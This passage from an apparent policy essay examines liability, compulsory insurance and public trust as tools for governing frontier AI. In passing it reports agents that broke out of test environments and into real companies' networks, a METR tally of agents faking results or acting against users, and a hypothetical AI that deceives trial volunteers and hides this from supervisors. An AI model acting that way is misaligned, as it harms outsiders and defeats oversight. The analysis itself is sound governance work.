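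The incidents so far support this argument less than they may seem to, because an open internet connection and an ignored warning are ordinary failures of care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car, because careful maintenance could have prevented it. A judge could say the same about Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Also, the *Restatement*'s rule concerns physical harm, so it might not help Hugging Face recover what it spent on investigators.

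Strict liability for tests alone could also discourage useful ones. Suppose a test costs $500,000 and, even with good precautions, has a 2 per cent chance of causing $20 million of harm to outsiders, or $400,000 on average. It would reveal flaws that the developer could fix cheaply, preventing $4 million of expected harm after release. Society gains $3.1 million from the test. But if victims of the released model recover only 20 per cent of the time, fixing the flaws saves the developer just $800,000. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only the $500,000 and runs the test. Under strict liability for testing accidents, it expects to pay

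$500,000 + $400,000 = $900,000

and skips the test. The developer would run it under strict liability if it also had to pay in full for harm after release, so a legislature that made only testing strict would be making a mistake.

Strict liability could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and under strict liability, notifying a victim would come close to admitting that it owed money. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule seems to fit better, because breaking into a stranger's network would be a serious crime if a person did it, and a developer that had properly isolated and monitored its tests could still defend itself.

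### Proposals after the incidents

At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their proposals concern the misuse of AI, which fits these cases poorly because nobody had told the agents to attack real companies. Criminal liability would also normally require proof of a guilty mind, so it would have the same weakness as the computer-crime statutes.

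Sam Altman's suggested framework has a clear advantage for harm caused during testing. Stanciuc reports that it would depend on what a company's models can do, so it could apply to a model that the developer never releases. Its value to victims would depend on whether it paid investigation costs and whether it replaced their existing claims. A developer might also delay measuring a capability if a bad result brought new liability, unless the law required the measurement.

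The liability act that Kim van Sparrentak has called for in the European Parliament would cover testing. To help a company like Hugging Face, it would have to go further than the abandoned AI Liability Directive and let victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion.

The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' hacking. Jahangir notes that the Commission's scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI may argue that the Act did not cover its internal model, and that an accidental escape is not a real-world test. The Commission could answer that developers must manage the risks of their most capable models throughout development.

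### What checks before release miss

The White House's voluntary framework gives officials access to models before release. That access comes too late to prevent an accident in training or testing, and officials never get it if the developer doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's agents, for example, first reached the internet in May, while the company was still training them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face is far too small to count as a catastrophe under that law.

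A check could have prevented these incidents only if it came before the dangerous test. An outside engineer could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, confirm that somebody is watching the agents, and find out who has the authority to stop the test after a warning. The engineer would not need to judge whether the model is safe to release. Developers could also agree in advance to pay for an affected company's investigation. This would give them a financial reason to pass the check, and it would let victims recover that cost even where neither negligence nor computer-crime law covers it.

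Victims also need someone to tell them what happened. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. The developer's own review may not be enough. In Anthropic's fourth incident, Claude broke into real systems in January during a test of the model's dangers, and nobody noticed until August.

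## Harms too large to pay for, and insurance

Any frontier developer could pay for the investigations that followed the break-ins of 2026, but it might not be able to pay for the harm from an epidemic that its model had helped someone start. A company that can't pay all the damages it might owe is judgment-proof, and Shavell's economic model predicts that such a company will take too little care.

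### How limited assets reduce care

Take the earlier example of a developer that spends x million dollars on care and has an accident with probability 0.1/(1 + x). This time the accident would cause $10 billion of harm, victims always sue, and the developer is strictly liable. The ideal level of care is

√(0.1 × 10,000) − 1 = 30.6

or about $31 million. If the developer owns only $1 billion, it acts as if the harm were $1 billion and spends

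√(0.1 × 1,000) − 1 = 9

or $9 million. Its chance of an accident is then 1 per cent instead of about 0.3 per cent. The cost to society, counting care and expected harm, is $109 million instead of $62 million. If the accident happens, the victims also go without $9 billion of compensation.

Real companies seem to behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of the effect among companies whose work can damage the environment.

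Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is especially weak here, because a company that would go bankrupt either way has no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a model release with a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case it would owe nothing.

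Ramakrishnan also describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
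| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the others, but on these figures the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced programme. If the advanced programme were sure to satisfy a court, the developer would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. The comprehensive programme costs $200 million, which is more than the developer expects to lose by staying with the basic one and being found negligent.

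A company that is running out of money may take even larger risks. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its assets. The company may take more care than is ideal if a lawsuit is the main threat to its survival. If poor sales are the main threat, every dollar spent on safety brings failure closer, and the company takes less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take. A start-up with six months of cash left might therefore release an AI model that a richer company would hold back.

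Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using 2025 figures, he found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, while many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money if their investors didn't panic. He concluded that other problems, such as the race for customers, probably distort developers' decisions more than being judgment-proof does. But the worst disasters could cost far more than $20 billion, and a loss of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of even the largest companies on his list.

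### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for harm from frontier AI. To make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, he would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the system could easily have caused a disaster too large to pay for.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues for strict liability because courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer for pedestrians. He expects them likewise to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

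Some precedent supports Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. But that ruling covers companies that knew or should have known about the danger, so it would help less with a risk nobody had recognised.

SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, uses strict liability more narrowly. The developer pays when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The owner of the emptied bank account would have a good claim under this rule, because the user had only told the model to make money.

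### Extra damages for a near miss

Weil illustrates the punitive damages with an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the injured participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

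The calculation needs another step if the smaller accident might never have happened. Let c be the chance of the catastrophe, H the harm it would cause, s the chance of the smaller accident and D the extra damages for each such accident. The developer expects to pay s × D, and this should equal the expected harm from the catastrophe:

s × D = c × H, so D = c × H / s

A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss is $10 million of expected harm. If a related small accident has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening, each one should carry extra damages of

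$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

These damages could change what the developer does. Suppose the small accident causes $20 million of harm, and a $4 million safeguard would halve the chance of both the accident and the catastrophe. With ordinary damages alone, the safeguard would save the developer 0.5% × $20 million = $100,000 in expected damages, so the developer wouldn't buy it. With the extra $1 billion, it would save $5.1 million, so the developer would buy it. The damages would also solve Ramakrishnan's problem of the two releases, because a near miss would cost the developer five times as much if the possible disaster were five times as large.

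Weil's clinical trial example does not divide the award by s. If that accident had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The right award would be $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer. As the accident becomes less likely, the required award grows until the developer is judgment-proof again.

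### Who could estimate the risk

Safety evaluations could help more in estimating the probability of the smaller accident than that of the catastrophe. If an accident happens once in a hundred uses, 10,000 realistic test runs should produce about 100 examples. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure, and they can't stage a real catastrophe. A tenfold error in the estimate would change the $1 billion award to $100 million or $10 billion.

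Evaluators could still give a jury useful evidence by testing whether the system in the clinical trial also deceives its supervisors when more is at stake, whether it has the skills to cause a disaster, and whether the safeguards that failed were also the main protection against one. Experts could use the results to argue about the risk, but not to calculate a precise probability.

Weil accepts that the risk is very hard to estimate, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury would also know more than a regulator, because it would have seen how the system failed. But the jury has to quantify the risk, whereas a regulator can require a safeguard after deciding only that the risk is serious.

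Official estimates of rare disasters can be badly wrong. In the 1970s, the US government's Rasmussen Report put the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core at one in 20,000 per year of operation. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurers' premiums that they put the chance at about one in 400. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. A jury using the official figure would have set extra damages 50 times lower than one using the insurers' figure.

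### Whether courts would award the money

American courts currently allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, which a claimant could seldom prove in an AI case. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. The participants in Weil's clinical trial would get 200 times their ordinary damages.

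A more helpful precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on ordinary damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include most victims of an AI catastrophe.

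Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to adopt his proposal. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement and announce the rule before the first accident, so developers could plan for it. It couldn't remove the constitutional limits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests paying part of the damages into a fund for AI safety, so a few claimants wouldn't receive all the money for a risk everybody faced.

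### Critics of the proposal

The scheme depends on warning shots, accidents that are small enough to pay for and reveal the danger of a larger one. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, a reader worried that the scheme would do nothing about a disaster that came without warning. Weil agreed that it works poorly if developers expect warnings to be rare, but he wasn't sure that any politically realistic policy would work much better in that case.

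Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the example above, a $4 million safeguard that halved only the small accidents would still save the developer $5.1 million, although it would prevent just $100,000 of expected harm. Weil proposes awarding the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. That makes sense in theory, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity.

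Extra damages also require someone to sue. The break-ins of 2026 look like warnings of larger harms, yet the victims don't appear to have sued. The prospect of $1 billion in extra damages would encourage claims, but it would also give a developer that discovered such an incident a much stronger reason to keep quiet about it.

Others fear that strict liability would discourage useful AI. Weil replies that strict liability should stop a project only if its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise work that mostly benefits people other than the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the counterexample of an openly available model that finds software flaws. It may help many defenders and a few criminals, and under strict liability its developer would have to pay for the damage the criminals caused, even though the defenders paid nothing for the model's help.

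Weil admits that liability can't address every way a disaster could happen. If one company publishes a model, a foreign rival learns from it, and a third company rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would hold the first company liable. Liability would also work poorly if a government took over the most powerful AI projects, or if another country's hackers stole a model that no private company could have protected.

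### How compulsory insurance works

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance against damages it would never pay. A law requiring insurance makes it pay for the risk every year. Under such a law, the developer in the earlier example, with $1 billion in assets and a possible harm of $10 billion, would have to insure the whole $10 billion. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is and charges exactly the expected loss, the annual premium is $100 million when the developer spends $9 million on care, and about $32 million when it spends $31 million. The developer then minimizes its total costs by spending the ideal $31 million.

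Insurance makes things worse if the insurer can't see how careful the developer is. The premium would then be the same whatever the developer did, so the developer would spend nothing on care and have a 10 per cent chance of an accident. An insurer that expected this would have to charge $1 billion, which is everything the developer owns.

Insurers therefore need to learn about their customers. They can inspect a company, charge it more if they find weaknesses, and refuse to cover it until it fixes them. Many cyber insurers, for example, require companies to protect accounts with more than a password. An AI insurer could require a developer to undergo independent evaluations and to isolate dangerous tests from the internet. It could also make the developer pay the first part of any loss.

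Weil would require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before training a model, a developer would need coverage based on the capabilities it expected, and before release, coverage based on those its evaluations had measured. It could release the model only if it convinced an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover at an affordable price, or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. A bad test result would then cost the developer money immediately, even if nobody was ever hurt.

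Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a legislature that wanted to combine insurance with Weil's extra damages would have to make an exception or call the payments something else. Even then, no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, since all American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion available to absorb losses, according to Trout.

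### When insurers reduce risk

Trout argues that whether insurance prevents more harm than it encourages depends partly on how badly people would behave without it, and partly on how hard the insurer tries to improve their behavior. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but says the company didn't fund the research.

Insurers do more to prevent losses when a few large customers could each cause a very large one. Inspecting a power station is worthwhile if an accident there could cost the insurer $500 million, but inspecting thousands of small shops usually isn't. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution had little benefit or made matters worse, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce them.

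Insurers that specialise in one industry also do better, especially mutual insurers, which their customers own. Competition can weaken their efforts, because an insurer that pays for safety research can't stop its rivals from using the results.

An insurer can sometimes avoid paying claims more cheaply than it can prevent accidents. Trout cites findings that some cyber insurers helped customers hire lawyers who buried damaging information, and that some employment insurers taught companies how to avoid lawsuits without treating workers better. He thinks strict liability reduces this problem because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. Strict liability also changes a dominant insurer's incentives. Under negligence, courts compare each company with its competitors, so an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer to keep safety standards low.

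Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but probably won't unless governments intervene. He compares two kinds of insurance law:

| | Law that would achieve little | Law that Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Mostly small, common ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
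| Insurance from a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

He would bar developers from buying insurance from their own subsidiaries, which would hardly challenge their parents' decisions. Insurers told him that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, and he doubts that they would voluntarily offer much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers didn't.

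The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell safe AI developers from dangerous ones, since cyber insurers have struggled to do this with their customers. Trout replies that insurers could still set conditions and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. A premium based only on scale might lead a developer to release fewer risky models, but it wouldn't fall if the developer made a model safer.

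History supports a cautious version of Trout's view. Insurers have coped reasonably well with dangers they had recognised, such as cyberattacks, but badly with those they hadn't thought about. Before 11 September 2001, they usually covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. A new kind of AI failure could surprise them in the same way.

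### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power in the United States combines compulsory insurance, shared liability and a cap. Early on, insurers wouldn't cover nuclear plants and most utilities wouldn't build them without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance, directed claims to their operators and promised government help with larger losses. Insurers pooled their money to provide the cover. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. In 2024 the arrangement had these layers:

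| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurers' pool | $500 million per site |
| Shared payment after an accident | The owners of all the country's reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Losses above both | Congress decides whether to pay | No fixed amount |

After a $40 billion accident, victims could count on $15.5 billion, and the other $24.5 billion would depend on Congress. If six AI developers shared liability this way, each would have to promise $2.5 billion to match the reactor owners' $15 billion. Each would then have a financial reason to care how safely the others operate.

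The insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the government regulator. But the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened at a plant it insured.

After that accident, operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. They also created a mutual insurer, which now requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections to help set premiums. Trout sees this as a model for AI. He notes that reactor owners had shared liability since 1975 without policing each other, perhaps because they would pay only after a disaster.

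Companies that share a reputation have a common reason to hide problems in their industry. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose poor practices at both companies, and they settled under pressure from other plant owners. A mutual insurer for AI would need outside supervision and a duty to publish what it learned, or its members might use it to keep safety problems private.

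The cap is the most disputed part of the comparison. In the formula used above, a developer that could cause $100 billion of harm should spend $99 million on care. If its liability were capped at $15 billion, it would spend about $38 million. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little damage, because beyond some point extra liability stops affecting safety work. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if regulators already know how to make a technology safe. He argues that regulators could write effective rules for nuclear plants, but that nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of increasingly powerful AI.

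Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether taxpayers should bear any of the risk created by private AI companies. Governments accept part of the risk of vaccines and nuclear power because the public benefits from them, but Tran thinks that case is less clear for AI. An AI disaster could also injure people in many countries, while an American fund might pay only Americans.

### Insurance for AI so far

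Most AI companies already have some insurance, but much of it is under policies that don't mention AI. Trout reports that in 2025 brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the losses so far, such as those from false statements by chatbots. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to make them clearer. In late 2025 Verisk, a company that writes standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, so a small business that uses a chatbot could lose its cover without noticing.

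New policies are replacing part of the cover that the exclusions remove. According to Tran, major insurers are piloting cover for losses caused by chatbots that make things up. Some specialist insurers check a system before they cover it. Munich Re, for example, examines how well a model performs before guaranteeing its performance, and Trout's employer combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against a standard it helped develop. These checks mainly concern errors that would cost a customer money, and they don't assess whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

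Insurance against catastrophes is much harder to find. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer will pay for any one event. No state law on frontier models appears to require more coverage. An insurer that won't pay for a disaster has no reason to audit the developer that might cause it.

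## How liability affects trust in AI and in its auditors

Damages and insurance pay people after something has gone wrong. A patient has to decide beforehand whether to follow a chatbot's medical advice, usually without being able to check how safe the advice is, so he has to trust the developer and perhaps an unfamiliar auditor. Supporters of AI liability often argue that it makes such trust easier. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew, described guarantees for victims as an investment in the AI industry that would help its products spread.

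### Trust and trustworthiness

Trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you, because you expect that they won't. They are trustworthy if that expectation is right. Trust can be badly misplaced, as it was in PIP's breast implants, which had been certified.

Trust also differs from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. People often rely on AI without trusting it much. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of people used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

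More trust in AI is not always better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people relied on AI assistance too much when their trust was high (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and too little when it was low. Over-reliance was worst when users rated their trust at 9 or 10.

A law that raises trust in AI without making it safer can do harm. Suppose people have a million medical conversations a year with a chatbot, and it gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000. If a meaningless safety seal leads people to have another 500,000 of these conversations instead of asking a doctor, the number of dangerous answers rises from 100 to 150, even though the chatbot is no worse than before. Liability should bring trust closer to how safe a product is, which means lowering trust in dangerous products.

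### How a promise to pay can reveal safety

Any developer can claim that its model is safe, but the claim is more believable if making it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. The economist Michael Spence analysed a version of this problem, in which buyers misjudge how often products fail, in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). A warranty can help these buyers because it costs more for a company whose products often break than for one whose products rarely do.

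Suppose two developers sell hospitals an AI system that calculates drug doses. The safer system seriously injures one patient in 10,000 and the riskier one injures five. Hospitals can't tell them apart, but they would pay $30 more per patient for a system they believed was the safer one. Each developer considers promising $100,000 to every patient its system injures:

- The safer developer expects the promise to cost 0.01% × $100,000 = $10 per patient, so it gains $20 by making it.
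- The riskier developer expects it to cost 0.05% × $100,000 = $50 per patient, so it would lose $20.

Only the safer developer makes the promise, so hospitals can tell which system is safer without testing either. The promise is like a bond that the developer forfeits if the promise turns out to be wrong.

Developers don't choose ordinary tort liability, so if the law made both developers pay for every injury, hospitals couldn't use liability to judge which system was safer. But the riskier system would cost $40 more per patient to supply, so its developer would have to make it safer or struggle to compete. Developers can still signal confidence in their systems by accepting more liability than the law imposes, for example by promising to pay for the investigation if their agents break into another company's network. People may infer that a developer lobbying for immunity lacks that confidence,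 although a careful company may also want immunity because it fears mistaken verdicts.

Liability for false statements has a similar effect on safety claims. If a company can lose a lawsuit for falsely saying it ran tests, making that claim is riskier for a company that skipped them. The state lawsuits against OpenAI could help in this way whatever their outcome, because other developers will know that attorneys general may check what they say.

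### When the signal fails

The promise reveals nothing if the riskier developer expects to pay too rarely. Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, points out that Spence and others had assumed that every customer with a valid claim would make it. Let r be the share of injured patients who do. The promise separates the two developers only if

$10 × r < $30 < $50 × r

so r must be above 60 per cent. If only 20 per cent of patients claim, the promise costs the riskier developer $10 per patient and earns it $30. Both developers then make the promise, and hospitals are back where they started. Patients may also be worse off than if nobody had promised anything, because a hospital that takes the promise as proof of safety might stop checking doses itself.

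Raising the payment can restore the signal. At a claim rate of 20 per cent, the developers would have to promise more than $300,000 per injury. But larger payments attract more false claims, and a developer close to bankruptcy can promise any amount. Insurance can also spoil the signal if the insurer can't tell the developers apart either and charges both the same premium.

An auditor's approval is also more believable if the auditor would lose a lot of money by giving a false one. The right to sue therefore gives the public little reason to trust an auditor that has too few assets to pay large damages.

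### Compensation and careless reliance

Liability can also make it reasonable to rely on a system whose safety is uncertain, by reducing what people lose if it fails. Suppose an AI agent that handles payments would save a small business $2,000 a year but might lose it $50,000. The owner should use the agent only if the yearly chance of losing the money is below

$2,000 / $50,000 = 4 per cent

If she expects to recover half of any loss, she can accept a chance of loss of up to 8 per cent. She doesn't think the agent is any safer, but in a sense she needs less trust in it because she is less vulnerable.

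This is a benefit if she had been avoiding a reasonably safe agent out of caution. But suppose the true chance is 6 per cent. The expected loss of $3,000 is more than the agent saves, yet she uses it because she bears only $1,500 of that loss and the developer bears the rest. If the developer knows the risk and adds $1,500 to its price, she will stop using the agent, as she should. This correction fails if the developer also underestimates the risk, or if the agent is free and the developer earns its money from advertising.

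Compensation can also make users less careful. If the owner spent $800 worth of her time approving payments, and this halved the risk to 3 per cent, it would prevent $1,500 of expected loss. But if she can recover half the loss, it saves her only $750, so she doesn't do it. Aircraft owners seem to have reacted this way, since they took more care after they lost the right to sue manufacturers. The problem should be smaller for injuries, because few people would risk kidney damage for a possible settlement.

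Many users are already careless. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66 per cent in the Melbourne survey rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Economists have therefore studied how to divide liability between developers and users. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the company operating an AI system liable for its false output can be desirable, but only if this leads the company to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a related problem in which a user acts on an AI prediction and may harm somebody else.

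None of this is a reason to compensate bystanders less, because compensation can't make them rely more on a model they never chose to use.

### What lawsuits reveal

Lawsuits can also reveal evidence that a company kept to itself, as the Meta trials did. Such evidence probably reduces trust in the company, justifiably.

Courts are an unreliable source of this information because a case may settle before trial, as *Garcia* did. Lawsuits also give a distorted picture because they concern failures. The cases against OpenAI describe a few conversations, so a parent can't use them to estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to a teenager in distress. That requires an evaluation on a representative sample of conversations. Such an evaluation can also correct an impression of danger that comes from a handful of shocking cases.

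### When enforcement crowds out honesty

Legal enforcement may also weaken people's reasons to behave well. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2000) tested this with 154 participants at two universities. In each round, one player decided whether to enter an agreement, and a second player decided whether to keep it. Each player earned 50 cents if they made no agreement and 150 cents if the second player kept the agreement.

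A player who broke the agreement faced a chance of enforcement. If enforcement succeeded, the first player still got 150 cents and the second got 120. If it failed, the first player got 20 cents and the second got 250. The chance of enforcement was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, which gives these average earnings in cents:

| Chance of enforcement | Second player, from breaking the agreement (150 from keeping it) | First player, if the second breaks it (50 from staying out) |
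|---|---|---|
| 10% | 237 | 33 |
| 50% | 185 | 85 |
| 90% | 133 | 137 |

At 90 per cent, even a selfish player keeps the agreement. At 10 per cent, the first player loses by dealing with a cheat, so she has reason to look for honest partners, and honest players get more agreements. At 50 per cent, the first player gains from dealing even with a cheat, so she has no need to be choosy, and cheats earn more than honest players. Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt whatever behaviour earns the most, so they predict that honesty will decline in this case.

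The experiment supported this prediction. Each session began with three rounds at one of the three enforcement levels, followed by six at 10 per cent. In the sessions where players repeatedly changed partners, they kept 41 per cent of agreements in the first of those six rounds and 77 per cent in the last. Players were more likely to keep agreements the longer they had played under weak enforcement, and less likely if they had started at 50 per cent. But strong enforcement produced the best results at first, and the effects of the early rounds faded.

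In this theory, moderate enforcement makes people's partners less trustworthy, but people are no less willing to enter agreements with them. This is worse than a simple loss of trust. American AI liability could have this effect if users assume the courts will protect them and stop comparing developers' safety records, while developers expect most victims to recover nothing.

The comparison has limits. Even when enforcement succeeded, a player who broke an agreement ended up only 30 cents worse off than an honest player. If enforcement had left him with 40 cents instead of 120, a 50 per cent chance of it would have been enough to deter him, since cheating would have earned 145 cents on average and honesty 150. In the theory, weak enforcement also encourages honesty only if people can tell who is honest. Few users can tell whether a frontier developer is honest, and bystanders don't get to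 choose which developer's model harms them.

A more recent experiment found that enforcement and trust can strengthen each other. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, had participants act as employers and workers over 15 rounds. Before the start, they showed employers real examples of either hard-working or lazy workers from earlier sessions, to make them more or less trusting. They also varied how much employers could enforce:

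- Under weak enforcement, employers could break their own promises about wages, and they couldn't recognise workers they had hired before.
- Under medium enforcement, wage promises were binding.
- Under strong enforcement, employers could also keep track of how each worker had performed.

Under weak enforcement, employers' trust made no difference. Under medium enforcement, trusting employers paid more and got more effort from workers, but the effect faded as employers learned that the high wages weren't worth it. Under strong enforcement, trusting employers could reserve high wages for workers who had earned them, and the gains lasted until near the end of the game. Distrustful employers gained little or nothing from better enforcement because they never offered good wages.

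For AI, this suggests that a right to sue will increase trust more if people can also see developers' track records through independent evaluations and public incident reports. This inference comes from a laboratory labour market, where the track records were of people rather than software.

The effect of law on trust may also depend on who makes the rules. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of this research, reports that laws imposed from outside tend to reduce the motivation to trust, while laws that participants adopt by vote tend to increase cooperation. Some people object that the threat of a lawsuit expresses distrust, which could discourage a conscientious professional from doing more than the law requires. That worry is reasonable for a family doctor and her patients, but much weaker for a large company and strangers who have no relationship with it to damage.

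### What businesses and the public think

The European Commission's case for AI liability rules relied partly on a telephone survey of 9,640 businesses in 30 European countries in early 2020. The *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* (Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues, 2020) found that 33 per cent of businesses in the EU called liability for potential damage a major external obstacle to adopting AI. The Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2022) highlighted a figure of 43 per cent, which applied only to companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started.

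The Commission also ranked liability among the top three external barriers to using AI. More businesses than cited liability had trouble hiring people with the right skills (57 per cent), paying for AI (52 per cent) or adapting their operations to it (49 per cent).

More fundamentally, the survey didn't measure trust. A business that worries about liability may fear having to pay, and if so, rules that help victims could make it even more reluctant to use AI. Or it may just want to know what the rules are, and then clear rules would help even if they were strict. The survey also predates ChatGPT by almost three years.

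In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), its staff predicted that people would lose trust in AI if victims went without compensation. They acknowledged that this problem had not yet arisen in any court case.

More recent surveys show strong support for outside checks. In June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 per cent of 1,690 American adults wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Only 9 per cent thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to protect the public. In August, Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 adults who should oversee AI, and 18 per cent chose an industry coalition.

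In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies to manage it (The Next Web, 2026). This may help explain the appeal of independent experts. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that people in both main parties trusted independent experts to set limits on AI, although Fathom campaigns for such a system. People who support independent review in principle may also not trust a particular auditor that works in a developer's offices.

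Liability is also popular. In an older poll, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73 per cent of voters wanted AI companies to be liable for harm their technology causes. The poll doesn't show that liability would make people trust these companies more, since people may want to be able to sue a company because they distrust it.

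### Experiments with certificates and liability

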